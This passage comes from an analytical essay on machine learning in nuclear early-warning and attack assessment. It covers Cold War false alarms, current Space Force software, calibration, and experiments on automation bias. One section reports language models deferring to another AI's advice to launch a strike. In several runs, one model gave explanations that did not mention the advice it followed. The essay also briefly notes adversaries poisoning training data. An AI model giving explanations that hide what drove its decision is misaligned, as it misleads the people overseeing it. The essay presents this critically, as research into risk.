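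The main public description of the model is in a review that the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, completed in February 1990. The National Security Archive obtained it in 2015 after a 12-year effort. According to the review, the model used about 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data, chosen largely because Soviet experts thought such factors had decided the Second World War. The model fixed American power at 100 and scored Soviet power against it. The KGB's specialists considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 but preferred 70. By 1984 the score had reportedly fallen to 45, and anything below 40 would count as dangerous inferiority.

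A single number of this kind combines many guesses that its readers can't see. Somebody had to decide how much weight to give a steel mill relative to a submarine, and the experience of 1941 is a doubtful guide to whether a government will start a nuclear war. The score could fall because the Soviet economy was stagnating, even if nobody in Washington had considered an attack. Nobody could test the thresholds of 60 and 40, because no superpower had ever launched a nuclear first strike on another.

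The KGB meanwhile told its officers abroad to look for signs of preparation for an attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said these signs included lights burning late in government offices and unusual drives for blood donors. He said officers reported them because Moscow wanted such reports, even when they did not believe an attack was coming. The alarming reports then seemed to justify Moscow's requests for more.

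VRYAN's falling score probably added to this demand, though the link is an inference. KGB leaders already feared an attack when they commissioned the model, and they might have sent out the same list without it. Either way, the reports could clearly reinforce the fear that had prompted them. An office window is about as likely to be lit on an ordinary evening as on the eve of a war, so a lit window is very weak evidence of an attack. But if officers report every lit window and no dark ones, their superiors see a growing file of reports that all seem to point to an attack. In Bayesian terms, the model raised the prior odds of an attack, and officers following the instructions sent back evidence with a likelihood ratio near one, which headquarters read as much stronger.

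American analysts disagreed about how frightened the Soviet leaders were. A 1984 intelligence estimate concluded that they did not see a genuine danger of imminent war. The 1990 review criticised this conclusion as too confident and stated that the United States "may have inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger". According to The World, Soviet nuclear forces went on alert during a war scare that began two months after Petrov's alarm. A false warning then would have reached people whose other sources all seemed to support it.

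### The clues, and what one shared picture would do to them

Fairly few things exposed the false warnings in these cases. The last column covers a hypothetical system in which one model combines all the sensor data and sends every command post the same finished picture.

| Clue | Where it helped | With one shared picture |
|---|---|---|
| Working sensors report nothing | November 1979, June 1980; a missing second radar in October 1979 | Survives only if officers can still see each sensor's data separately |
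| Command posts show different numbers | May and June 1980 | Disappears |
| The display makes no sense as a sequence of events | June 1980; the 1978 alarm from a radar that should have reported last | Weakens if the model smooths its output or hides which sensor reported when |
| The attack is an implausible size | Petrov, 1983 | Survives, but misleads if the enemy plans a small attack |
| Better tracking moves the predicted impact | March 1980 | Survives if the model updates its forecast and officers wait |
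| The predicted impact time passes | October 1979 | Survives, but too late for launch under attack |
| The political setting is calm | 1960 | Survives if officers judge it separately from the model |

The political setting is the least documented clue. In a much-repeated story from October 1960, a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and NORAD's deputy commander asked where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was. He was in New York, which made a Soviet attack on the United States seem unlikely. The memos from 1979 and 1980 do not list political calm among the reasons for rejecting a warning, though it may have mattered without anyone writing it down. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that officials might have reacted more sharply if the same alarms had come during a confrontation with Moscow. But Petrov rejected his warning during one of the tensest months of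 the Cold War, so people can catch a false warning even when tensions are high.

If the model already uses political intelligence, officers can also count that evidence twice. Political tension would raise the model's estimated probability of an attack, and an officer would then find that estimate more convincing because of the same tension.

The false warning of November 1979 is the closest thing to a test of what happens when every command post relies on the same picture. The false raid was a plausible size, and every post received it, so officers could not have found the error by comparing screens. They caught it within a minute because satellite and radar data also reached them by paths that did not run through NORAD's display. Without those paths, they would have had nothing to check the raid against.

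There are still good reasons to want a shared picture. In June 1980 each post spent time working out why its numbers differed from the others', and Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" even after everyone knew that the data were wrong. They wondered whether crews could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come first. Brown feared that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a true one. A real attack could also produce conflicting numbers, because damaged links and destroyed radars would leave command posts with different information. An officer trained on June 1980 might dismiss those conflicting reports as a fault.

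Direct sensor feeds would also help less against some of a model's errors. In November and June the sensors showed no missiles because the false ones came from inside the computers. A model that misreads sunlight as a launch, as Petrov's satellite system did, starts from a real signal, so an officer who checked the satellite data would see a bright spot where the model reported a launch. He would then need to know how such spots usually look, or wait for the radars. A missile fired from a submarine close to the coast might land before the radars could confirm or rule out an attack.

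## What machine learning would do in attack assessment

American warning crews have used automation for decades, most of it built from rules that programmers wrote. Machine learning is now entering the routine work of sorting satellite signals for the crews. No public document shows a machine-learning model being used to make or draft an attack assessment.

### What is in use, on order and only proposed

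The best public evidence on current use comes from an unclassified workshop of 30 nuclear and AI specialists in Washington in February 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports that participants broadly understood AI to be part of nuclear command systems already, mainly in early warning and signal processing. The federation's example, however, was "classic" AI, or software that follows programmed rules, used to fuse data from several command centres for tactical warning. The federation thought the United States was "likely exploring" machine learning as well. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green also distinguished rule-based systems from machine learning in *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019). They thought rule-based systems often improved reliability in predictable settings but often performed poorly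 in unfamiliar ones.

Machine learning has probably reached satellite processing since the workshop. On 23 September 2025 the squadron at Buckley accepted new software from the FORGE program, which processes missile-warning data from SBIRS and will later process data from its successors. Space Operations Command announced gains in speed and accuracy but did not mention machine learning. SciTec (2025), which developed the software, said that "AI/ML throughout the stack" helped crews detect more missiles sooner and track them for longer. SciTec was advertising its product and gave no figures, but it presumably knows whether the software uses machine learning.

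Northrop Grumman has developed a narrower tool, False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning. The idea won $3 million in a Space Force competition in 2022. *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) reported that personnel were tracking more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. Those figures imply five or six real events a month. Hayes reports six to 20 missiles in a quiet shift, so the two sources must be counting different things.

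The software examines dozens of features of each track, such as speed, motion and altitude. In a trial on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, it was able to remove 80 percent of the false ones without discarding a real one. Northrop Grumman's web page *Ground Systems* gives the figure as 70 percent and describes the training data as archived SBIRS tracks.

The filter lost no real missiles, which is encouraging, but the strength of that result depends on how many of the tracks were real, which Sodders does not report. If a filter loses none of *n* independent real tracks, its true loss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. If the trial had the same mix as daily operations, it contained about 83 real tracks, and the filter could be losing up to 3.6 percent of real missiles. With 10,000 real tracks, the limit would be 0.03 percent. Either limit would apply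 only to missiles like those in the archive.

Accounts also differ on what happens to a track that the software rejects. Sodders describes a reduction in the false events "presented to operators". John Stengel, a Northrop director, told C4ISRNET in January 2024 that the system would still show a doubtful track to an operator, who would decide. The difference matters because a crew can overrule the software only on tracks it is shown.

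The Space Force expected to accept the software by March 2025, and *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* (Reim) also gave 2025 as the start of operational use. It is not publicly clear whether that happened. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi 2026), published in November, still describes the tool as one Northrop was developing in 2024.

The Pentagon is also trying to buy something much broader. Its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys technology from commercial companies, set a deadline of 24 September 2026 for proposals. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* is a call for software that would combine live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, geospatial data and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. DIU's requirements include the following:

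- Results must reach the display within five seconds of the data's arrival, with a goal of two seconds.
- Outputs must come with a confidence score, transparent reasoning and data provenance, meaning a record of where the data came from.
- Alerts must suit work in which an analyst takes part in each decision, work that a person only supervises, and fully automated work.
- The software must produce displays for operators and also send results directly to other machines, to drive automated command and control.

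DIU's description of the project does not mention ITW/AA, NORAD or nuclear warning. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) treats it as a missile-defence tool. Agahi cites the project in an article on nuclear early warning. It is a fair example of what the Pentagon wants from AI, but it does not show that nuclear commanders will use the tool.

A successful prototype could go into production for other parts of the department without further competition. Getting it into ITW/AA would probably be harder. DIU favours suppliers who can retrain and redeploy their models automatically, while ITW/AA has boards that control every change to the network. A retrained model is in effect a new model, so earlier test results may not apply to it.

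Strategic Command has spoken about AI only in general terms. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, argued in autumn 2024 that AI and data analytics "provide decision advantage", according to Breaking Defense. A later commander, Admiral Richard Correll, told the command's annual symposium that the Pentagon was integrating AI while it modernised nuclear command and control (Salem, in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*). Neither statement shows whether AI would help assess an attack. Scharre and Depp judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026) that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis.

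Missile defence may well adopt machine learning first. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior military leaders see a key role for AI in the command system of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield.

### Five tasks a model could take over

"AI in early warning" could refer to any of five tasks, which differ greatly in how well anyone can test them.

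| Task | What goes in | What comes out | Human judgment it replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering tracks | Brightness, speed, motion and altitude of a hot spot | A score for "real" or "false", or a shorter list of tracks | A crew's decision that a signal deserves attention |
| Typing missiles | Brightness over time, burn time and flight path | A missile type, or a probability for each type | The crew's comparison with stored profiles |
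| Fusing sensors | Satellite and radar tracks, possibly with intelligence | One track with one confidence score | The decision that two reports describe the same object, and how strongly one supports the other |
| Predicting targets or intent | Tracks, a map of possible targets, past behaviour and intelligence | A ranked list of targets, or a label such as "attack on silos" | The commander's inference about what the enemy wants |
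| Writing the summary | The fused picture and other reports | A few sentences for the conference | An officer's choice of what to mention, and with how much doubt |

Filtering has the best training data, because crews usually find out soon afterwards whether a track was a missile. The crew and the radars still check any false track that gets through, but the later stages never see a real missile that the filter deletes, so they cannot correct the error. Designers therefore have good reason to let doubtful tracks through.

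A model that identifies missile types could express some of the uncertainty that a single label leaves out. It might give a 60 percent chance of one type and a 30 percent chance of another, which would help officers because the type affects both the estimated position and the likely number of warheads. But a model with a fixed list of types has to choose from that list even when the missile is new, unless its designers add a "none of these" option.

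New missiles keep appearing. In *Fiscal Year 2027 Priorities and Posture of United States Space Command*, Whiting (2026), the general who heads Space Command, told senators in March that China had unveiled a new intercontinental missile, the DF-61, the previous September. Whiting also said that China was developing weapons that could approach from any direction to evade the warning radars. Stengel acknowledged that engineers would have to add each new weapon to the training data.

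A fusion model would address the problem of matching satellite and radar tracks. It could learn to allow a wider margin where a sensor's measurements are poorer. DIU also wants software that can tell apart objects flying close together, which an officer counting warheads needs.

A model trained on test flights might improve forecasts of where manoeuvring warheads will hit. Inferring intent is a very different problem, because no sensor measures it. DIU nevertheless wants the Synthesis Engine to uncover "predictive threat behaviors" and attribute events to particular actors. Participants in the federation's workshop listed predicting an adversary's behaviour among the riskier uses of AI. Agahi objects that a model may lack the political and military context needed to judge whether a launch is a threat. Classified intelligence reports would supply some of that context, but the model would still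 have no past nuclear attack from which to learn what intent looks like.

A language model would write the summary. The Federation of American Scientists found it unclear whether the United States was considering such models for nuclear command. Language models sometimes produce false statements, but their omissions may be harder to notice. A summary could be accurate in every sentence and still omit that a radar with a clear view had detected nothing. A fixed form with a line for each sensor would be more awkward to read, but it would leave a blank beside that radar.

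### What crews and leaders could gain

Crews face 6,500 potential events a month, or about 217 a day. If nearly all are false, cutting false events by 80 percent would leave about 43 a day, so a crew could spend five times as long on each. Stengel expects the need for this filtering to grow, because more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks.

A good filter could also make the system more sensitive to small attacks. Turner's hypothetical system, described earlier, required 11 detections in five minutes to issue a warning. Suppose a filter removed 80 percent of the false detections and no real ones. By Turner's formulas, designers could then lower the requirement to six detections and still have slightly less than one false warning a year.

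| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| False detections an hour | 20 | 4 |
| Detections needed in five minutes | 11 | 6 |
| False warnings a year | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Chance of missing a 20-missile attack | 5 percent | Less than 0.01 percent |
| Chance of catching a 10-missile attack | None | 85 percent |

These gains are large, but the calculation assumes that the remaining false detections occur independently. They may not, because a filter could remove the easy cases and leave clusters of reflections that closely resemble missiles.

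Machine learning could also help detect sensor faults earlier. Agahi suggests that AI could examine sensor readings for unusual patterns and alert operators when a warning comes from faulty equipment. The chip that caused the June 1980 alarms had produced a false display on 28 May, six days before bomber crews started their engines. A simple rule that compared outgoing missile counts with sensor tracks could have stopped those false alarms without machine learning. A learned model would be more useful for faults that nobody has thought to write a rule for, such as a detector whose readings slowly drift.

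Fault prediction could also help keep officers from mistaking an ordinary sensor outage in a crisis for a sign of attack. If maintenance data had shown the day before that a radar part was about to fail, officers would have an explanation for the outage. But software that detects unusual readings can't necessarily tell whether they come from a broken sensor or an unprecedented attack, since either could produce them. It should flag a suspect sensor but leave it connected.

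Advocates such as Sarah Mineiro mention saving time more than any other benefit. In Marsh's 1985 timetable, labelling a satellite report and making the commander's assessment took about half a minute each, so faster analysis could save perhaps a minute in all. Waiting for the radars took up most of the remaining time, and faster analysis would not shorten that wait.

One extra minute adds little to the 17 to 21 minutes a president might have against a land-based missile, but it would be valuable against a submarine missile, which leaves three minutes at most. More sensitive satellite processing, of the kind SciTec describes, might add more time by detecting the rocket earlier.

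Leaders could save much more time, three to seven minutes, by acting on the model's reading of the satellite data without waiting for radar. But they would then be deciding without data from the second sensor. Some workshop participants also worried that faster analysis would encourage faster decisions, leaving leaders with less time in practice. The federation recommends comparing AI with other ways of gaining time, including changes in nuclear doctrine, before adopting it.

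### What a model would learn from

Scharre's objection that nobody has training data for nuclear war applies to some of the five tasks much more than to others. Whiting reported that American sensors tracked more than 6,000 missile launches in 2025, and that Iran fired over 500 ballistic missiles at Israel that year, in mass salvos. A model that filters missiles or identifies their type could therefore be trained on plenty of real launches, including salvos. But most of these were not intercontinental missiles, and none carried a nuclear weapon towards North America.

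The real record contains no nuclear attacks on North America. A model trained only on that record could classify every event as "no attack" and achieve perfect accuracy on it, but would miss a real attack, so its designers would have to add simulated ones. If the simulated tracks are cleaner than real ones, or follow the patterns of a particular war plan, the model may learn to recognise simulations instead of attacks. It could then give a low score to a real attack if the data were messy and radars were missing.

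A model could also make the opposite error. If it were trained on simulated raids, it would probably have scored the exercise data of November 1979 as a very convincing attack, because the data would have closely matched its training examples.

Test launches don't fill this gap. A government usually fires one or two missiles in a test, often from a familiar site and after giving notice. In a crisis, missiles might come from unusual places while some sensors were damaged or jammed. AI specialists call such a difference between training and real conditions "distribution shift", and the Federation of American Scientists lists it among the known weaknesses of AI.

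Scharre went further and said that AI cannot respond flexibly to novel conditions. That is too strong a claim about AI in general, since the largest models now handle many problems unlike those in their training, but a filter fitted to one archive of satellite tracks is a much narrower tool. Even if a more capable model did well on other unfamiliar problems, that would be weak evidence of how well it would do at attack assessment, and nobody can run the test that would settle the question.

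The sensors also change. The Space Force is replacing its older satellites, as Albon reported. A more sensitive satellite will detect things that the older ones missed, so a model trained on SBIRS tracks may need new examples before its scores mean the same thing.

An enemy might also try to deceive the model by altering the signals that reach it or corrupting its training data. Horowitz and colleagues warned in 2019 that false data could lead a neural network to a wrong answer with high confidence, which means that a high score does not rule out deception. They added that no complete defence was known, and the federation still listed both kinds of attack as weaknesses in 2025.

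### How fusion can spread one error

A fused model can make radar evidence depend on satellite evidence while the two still look separate on the screen. Suppose a radar normally shows a false track in one of every 1,000 cases when no missile is present. To find faint warheads, the fusion software lowers the radar's detection threshold wherever a satellite has reported a launch. The radar then detects more real warheads, but its rate of false tracks in those places rises to one in 50.

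With the illustrative figures used earlier, a satellite report and an independent radar track on an ordinary day bring the odds of an attack to 10 to 1 in favour, a probability of 91 percent. If the radar track was found with the lower threshold, its likelihood ratio is about 50 instead of 1,000, and the odds are 1 to 2, a probability of 33 percent. The display might read "confirmed by satellite and radar" in both cases.

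Lowering the threshold is often sensible, and a well-designed model would account for it in its score. But officers might wrongly treat the two sensors as independent when the software had already used one to interpret the other.

Shared software can cause the same error in data from two satellites. According to Space Operations Command, FORGE will support SBIRS and several new groups of satellites. If a flaw in the common processing turns a certain kind of reflection into a missile track, a second satellite viewing the same reflection may produce the same false track, and stereo coverage would then give a precise position for a missile that does not exist.

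### What a confidence score means

DIU asks for confidence scores but does not mention calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual frequency. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every score *s*,

P(the event is real | the model's score is *s*) = *s*

To check this, testers group past cases by score and count how many in each group were real. The numbers here are illustrative:

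| Score for "this track is a missile" | Tracks with that score | Real missiles | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 2,000 | 190 | 9.5 percent |
| 50 percent | 400 | 204 | 51 percent |
| 90 percent | 1,000 | 700 | 70 percent |

This model is well calibrated at low and medium scores but overconfident at 90 percent, where three tracks in ten are false. A common summary measure averages the gap between score and frequency, weighted by the number of tracks. Here the average is about 6 percentage points, even though the gap at the top is 20 points. Adding a million obviously false tracks with scores near zero would bring the average close to zero without making the high scores any more reliable.

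Testers can build such a table for missile tracks, because they have thousands of real ones, but not for a large nuclear attack on North America. If the model has never given such an attack a score of 90 percent, the table's 90 percent row is empty. If it has done so ten times in peacetime, all ten were false alarms and the model is clearly overconfident. Testers could therefore use the record to identify a bad model, but not to confirm that a good model's 90 percent was right.

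Very low scores are almost as hard to check. Suppose a model puts the chance of an attack at 1 in 100,000 on an ordinary day. By the same 3/*n* rule, testers would need about 300,000 days, or 820 years, without an attack to show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate was no higher.

Simulation lets testers fill in the table, but the frequencies then depend on how many attacks they chose to simulate. A model trained on equal numbers of attacks and non-attacks starts, in effect, from even odds. To use its score in the real world, someone has to correct for this:

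real odds = odds implied by the score × (real prior odds ÷ prior odds in training)

A score of 99.9 percent implies odds of about 1,000 to 1. If the training odds were even and the real prior odds are 1 to 100,000, the corrected odds are 1 to 100, a chance of about 1 percent. Engineers know how to make this correction, but it requires the real prior, which nobody has measured.

### Counting the crisis twice

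If a model's inputs include intelligence about a crisis, its score already includes a current estimate of the prior, and officers could count the crisis a second time when they interpret the score. The following example uses the earlier illustrative odds and a single satellite report.

| Step | Odds of an attack | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, before any report | 1 to 100,000 | 0.001 percent |
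| The crisis makes an attack 100 times more likely | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1 percent |
| A satellite report multiplies the odds by 1,000; the model gives this score | Even | 50 percent |
| An officer allows for the crisis again | 100 to 1 | 99 percent |

The last step is wrong because the model's 50 percent already accounts for the crisis. No officer would do this arithmetic during a conference, but someone could easily make the same mistake by instinct. "The computer gives it 50 percent, and look at what has happened this week" sounds like good judgment, but it would be right only if the score came from the sensors alone.

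An officer can also count calm twice. Suppose that in a calm period a satellite and an independent radar bring the odds to 10 to 1 in favor of an attack, and the model correctly reports a 91 percent probability. An officer who thinks that nobody starts a nuclear war in a calm period might dismiss the warning, although the 91 percent already accounts for how unlikely an attack was before the sensors detected anything.

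Procedures could build in the same double counting. Under the Cold War rule that Blair described, strategic intelligence and data from one type of sensor could together justify high confidence. If officers applied that rule to a fused score that already included the intelligence, they would count the intelligence twice every time.

Intelligence reports can also repeat the sensor evidence. An agency might report a possible launch because it received the same satellite detection, and a model that takes in both would count one hot spot twice. The provenance records that DIU wants could reveal this if they traced each report to its original observation, not just to the agency that supplied it.

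Designers could avoid much of the problem by reporting the sensor evidence separately, as a likelihood ratio that includes no political intelligence. If they reported only a combined score, they could at least state the prior behind it, so that someone could recover the likelihood ratio by dividing the odds in the score by the prior odds. A sensor-only figure would be somewhat less accurate when the political setting helps to interpret an odd track. The commander would also have to supply the prior, as commanders do now.

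## How a machine's assessment could settle a conference in advance

A conference about a missile report opens with someone stating what has happened. The officers can dispute that statement, but it largely determines what they discuss. Framing means setting in advance which question people ask, which evidence they see and which answer they treat as the default. Some framing is unavoidable in a call that lasts only a few minutes. A machine-learning assessment could constrain the discussion more than a crew's report does, because it could supply a conclusion, a probability and a category of attack before the first officer spoke.

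### Anchors, labels and defaults

People's estimates tend to move towards the first number they hear, which psychologists call anchoring. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974, people watched a rigged wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of UN members were African countries. The median answer was 25 percent among those who saw 10 and 45 percent among those who saw 65. Unlike the wheel's number, a model's score contains real information, so officers ought to move towards it to some extent, but they would all be moving towards the same number.

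Suppose that five officers, working without a model, would put the chance of an attack at 10, 20, 30, 50 and 70 percent. A model then reports 90 percent, and each officer moves halfway from his own estimate to the model's. Their estimates become 50, 55, 60, 70 and 80 percent. The average has risen from 36 to 63 percent, and the gap between the highest and lowest estimates has halved. Anyone who polled the officers would find that none of them thought an attack unlikely, and could easily conclude that five people had each weighed the evidence and agreed.

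A category can have a larger effect than a number because it suggests what to do next. In the Cold War procedure, officers offered the president responses that planners had already prepared. The label "limited attack on missile fields" would naturally lead officers to the responses written for that case, including launching the threatened missiles before impact. But the model might have given that category a probability of only 45 percent, with 35 percent for an attack on a naval base and 20 percent for no attack at all. If the display shows only the most likely category, the officers will be planning for an event that is probably not happening, according to the model's figures. How staff match responses to attacks is secret, so outsiders can't tell how strong this effect would be.

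The leading explanation can also determine which evidence the officers see. Fusion software assigns tracks to events. If it favours tracks that fit an attack from a certain patch of ocean, it may filter out a track heading the wrong way as clutter. The officers would then never see a track that gave them reason to doubt the attack.

Procedure can also bias the decision toward accepting the machine's assessment. An officer who accepts a certified system's output has done what everyone expects, but one who rejects it has to explain why, with senior people listening. If he is wrong, he has overruled a working machine while missiles were in the air. Suppose he expects nine times as much blame for rejecting a true warning as for endorsing a false one, and let *p* be his own estimate of the chance of an attack. To minimise his expected blame, he should reject the warning only if 9*p* < 1 − *p*,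 that is, if *p* is below 10 percent. An officer who privately thought the alarm had an 80 percent chance of being false would still endorse it. The rules for theatre warning already have a similar bias, since a missed missile is the only error that counts as a "mission failure".

Finally, several command posts may report the same model output. Suppose that in a crisis the prior odds of an attack are 1 to 1,000, and that the model's warning is 100 times more likely during an attack than without one. The warning raises the odds to 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9 percent. A listener who treats the same warning from a second command post as separate evidence would multiply by 100 again and reach 10 to 1, or about 91 percent, even though the second report adds no new information about whether an attack is under way.

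### One imagined event, told twice

In this invented example, nobody has fired anything. A week of naval incidents in the North Atlantic has made an attack ten times more likely than on an ordinary day, which puts the prior odds at 1 to 10,000. Sunlight on high cloud produces two bright moving spots about 1,500 kilometres east of Massachusetts, which a satellite reports as two launches. Software selects where the nearest warning radar searches and lowers its detection threshold there. The radar picks up one faint track.

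In the first version, the officers hear from both crews. The satellite crew reports two launches heading west, seen by a single satellite. The radar crew reports a weak track near one of the predicted positions and nothing near the other. One officer asks where the second missile is. The radar crew answers that it should be visible by now, and adds that even the first track appeared only after the threshold was lowered. Another officer asks about reflections, and the satellite crew finds that the sun is at an angle that could cause them. Someone asks why anybody would start a nuclear war with two missiles. After two minutes, the weak track has disappeared, and the NORAD commander assesses that there is no attack.

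In the second version, the call opens with a line already on every screen: limited attack, two submarine-launched missiles, probable target Washington, confirmed by satellite and radar, 99 percent. An officer asks how long remains until impact. Others ask whether anyone has reached the president, whether the flying command posts are moving and which responses are ready. These questions are sensible for people who believe they have six minutes, but they all assume the missiles are real.

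| Question | After two sensor reports | After the machine's headline |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the second missile on radar? | Arises at once, because the crews give different numbers | Disappears, because "confirmed by radar" seems to cover both missiles |
| Did the radar find its track unaided? | The radar crew can say that it did not | Disappears, because the line omits how the radar found the track |
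| Could sunlight explain the spots? | The satellite crew can check the sun's angle | Seems settled, because 99 percent leaves so little room for it |
| Why fire only two missiles? | Nobody has an explanation, so the number looks odd | Seems settled, because "limited attack" sounds like an explanation |
| How long until impact? | Comes up alongside the doubts | Comes first |

The fourth row matters because the small size of the reported attack was Petrov's main reason for doubting his computer. A label can make an oddly small attack look like a type that planners have already named.

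The sensor evidence is identical in both versions, and it supports neither certainty nor a quick dismissal. Using the earlier illustrative ratio, the satellite report multiplies the odds by 1,000 and brings them to 1 to 10. Suppose the radar detects a real missile in that area 90 percent of the time, and that with the lowered threshold it shows a false track at one in 50 empty positions. The chance of exactly one track at the two positions is then:

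- if two missiles are flying, 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 percent;
- if none are flying, 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 3.9 percent.

The radar's likelihood ratio is 18 ÷ 3.9, or about 4.6, which raises the odds of an attack to 0.46 to 1, a probability of 31 percent. A poorly built model could reach 99 percent from the same readings if it ignored the missing track and assumed the radar had found the other one unaided, with its normal rate of one false track in 1,000. The likelihood ratio would then be 0.9 ÷ 0.001, or 900, and the odds would be 90 to 1.

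A well-built model would report the 31 percent, which is a better estimate than most people could produce in their heads under stress. But officers in the second version can't tell whether their model is well built, because a poor one could also truthfully display "satellite and radar". Officers in the first version can see that two and one don't match without doing any arithmetic.

The first version makes people look somewhat better than they were. In October 1979, the person speaking for NORAD kept repeating "high confidence" about what was probably a piece of falling debris. If the missiles had been real, two minutes of good questions would have used most of the president's time to decide, which is three minutes at best for a submarine-launched missile on Marsh's timetable.

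### Experiments on people and AI advice

Researchers have measured how readily people defer to a machine, mostly in simpler tasks than threat assessment. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants judged whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten timed rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, after the participant answered, an adviser offered an opinion and the participant could keep or change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it was thoroughly tested or still in testing, and whether it was right.

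People changed their answers 23 percent of the time after receiving advice. This understates how often they changed their answers when the advice disagreed with them, because random advice would have matched their first answer about half the time. If nearly all the changes followed contrary advice, people changed their answers in as many as 46 percent of disagreements. Some of those changes were improvements, since half the advice was correct.

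With AI advice, the estimated rate of switching was 20 percent among people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent among people with some, and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. The differences are modest, but they are a concern for a conference because most participants would know the warning model from a briefing and a few exercises, and so might resemble the group that switched most. After AI advice, participants who had got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with perfect scores.

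The closest test on future officers is more encouraging. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. It compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1), against 18.2 percent (15.0 to 21.3) for the comparison group. These figures are adjusted for practice scores, background in AI and other differences.

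Military training may explain the gap, but cadets differ from other students in many ways, and the two surveys were three years apart. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one still in testing, while the public barely distinguished the two. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is normally good judgment, but every component of the certified warning network would come with the equivalent of the "extensively tested" description, even for kinds of attack on which nobody could have tested it.

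A smaller survey experiment, done for an undergraduate thesis, put people in a position closer to Petrov's. Its 113 participants each went through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had 105 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also received a risk assessment that supposedly came from an AI trained on military data. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the AI gave a 67 percent chance of a nuclear launch and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

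| Group | Launched a nuclear strike in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8 percent |
| AI that had been reliable in the first four crises | 31.4 percent |
| AI that had made one glaring error in the first four | 9.1 percent |

The percentages fit 3 of 34 people, 11 of 35 and 4 of 44. With groups this small, the true gap between the first two could be from about 5 to 41 percentage points. Participants also received the assessment together with advice to attack, so the results don't show whether they believed the 67 percent or just followed the advice. No group received the same advice from a human expert, which might have swayed people just as much. Still, all the participants could read the indicators that contradicted the AI, and many of those whose AI had been reliable launched anyway.

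In a second experiment, two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, replaced the participants, and each was run ten times per condition. Without AI advice, neither launched in the fifth crisis. After advice from the reliable AI, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. Both models are now several generations old, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. The result is still a reason not to assume that a second model, asked to check the first, would judge independently. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 did not mention the AI's advice as a reason, so anyone reading its explanation would have thought it relied on the indicators alone.

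### How far volunteers resemble a trained watch

Horowitz and Kahn chose aircraft identification partly because fairly junior personnel do that job, and they saw no reason to expect the public to do it very differently. Ordinary adults are therefore a reasonable stand-in for someone sorting tracks at a console, but a much weaker one for a NORAD commander. Officers on watch know their sensors, practise for emergencies and deal with false signals every day, whereas 68 percent of participants in the thesis experiment reported no significant relevant expertise.

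Experience could also make officers more trusting. The volunteers used their AI adviser for only a few minutes, while a crew might work with a model for years and almost never see it fail badly. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The thesis experiment fits that finding, since only the group whose AI had a clean record launched at the higher rate.

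The cadets, who took part for bonus points worth 0.1 percent of their course total, had far less at stake than officers assessing a possible nuclear attack. Fear of starting a nuclear war might make officers far more careful than any survey participant, or stress might make them accept the clearest answer on the screen. Officers with a faint radar track also often can't find the right answer by looking, as a careful participant always could in the easier aircraft rounds.

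All of these experiments tested people one at a time. A group should be much harder to mislead if its members judge separately. If each of five officers had an 8.3 percent chance of following wrong advice, independently of the others, all five would follow it only about four times in a million. But officers who see the same headline and hear each other's reactions aren't independent, so the true figure could be far higher. The group's risk of following wrong advice also depends on whether one doubter could stop the other four. Kahn and colleagues suggest future laboratory experiments with teams to test whether standing orders could lead people to trust an algorithm too much.

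Showing a confidence score may not add to the problem. *Engaging with AI* (2025), a study of how interface design affects high-stakes decisions, found that people relied on an AI more when they saw its confidence, but also got better at relying on it when it was right and not when it was wrong. Detailed written reasoning had little effect on their reliance. The benefit of showing confidence depends on the scores being well calibrated, which testers can't confirm for a large nuclear attack.

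### A false report about a Chinese ship

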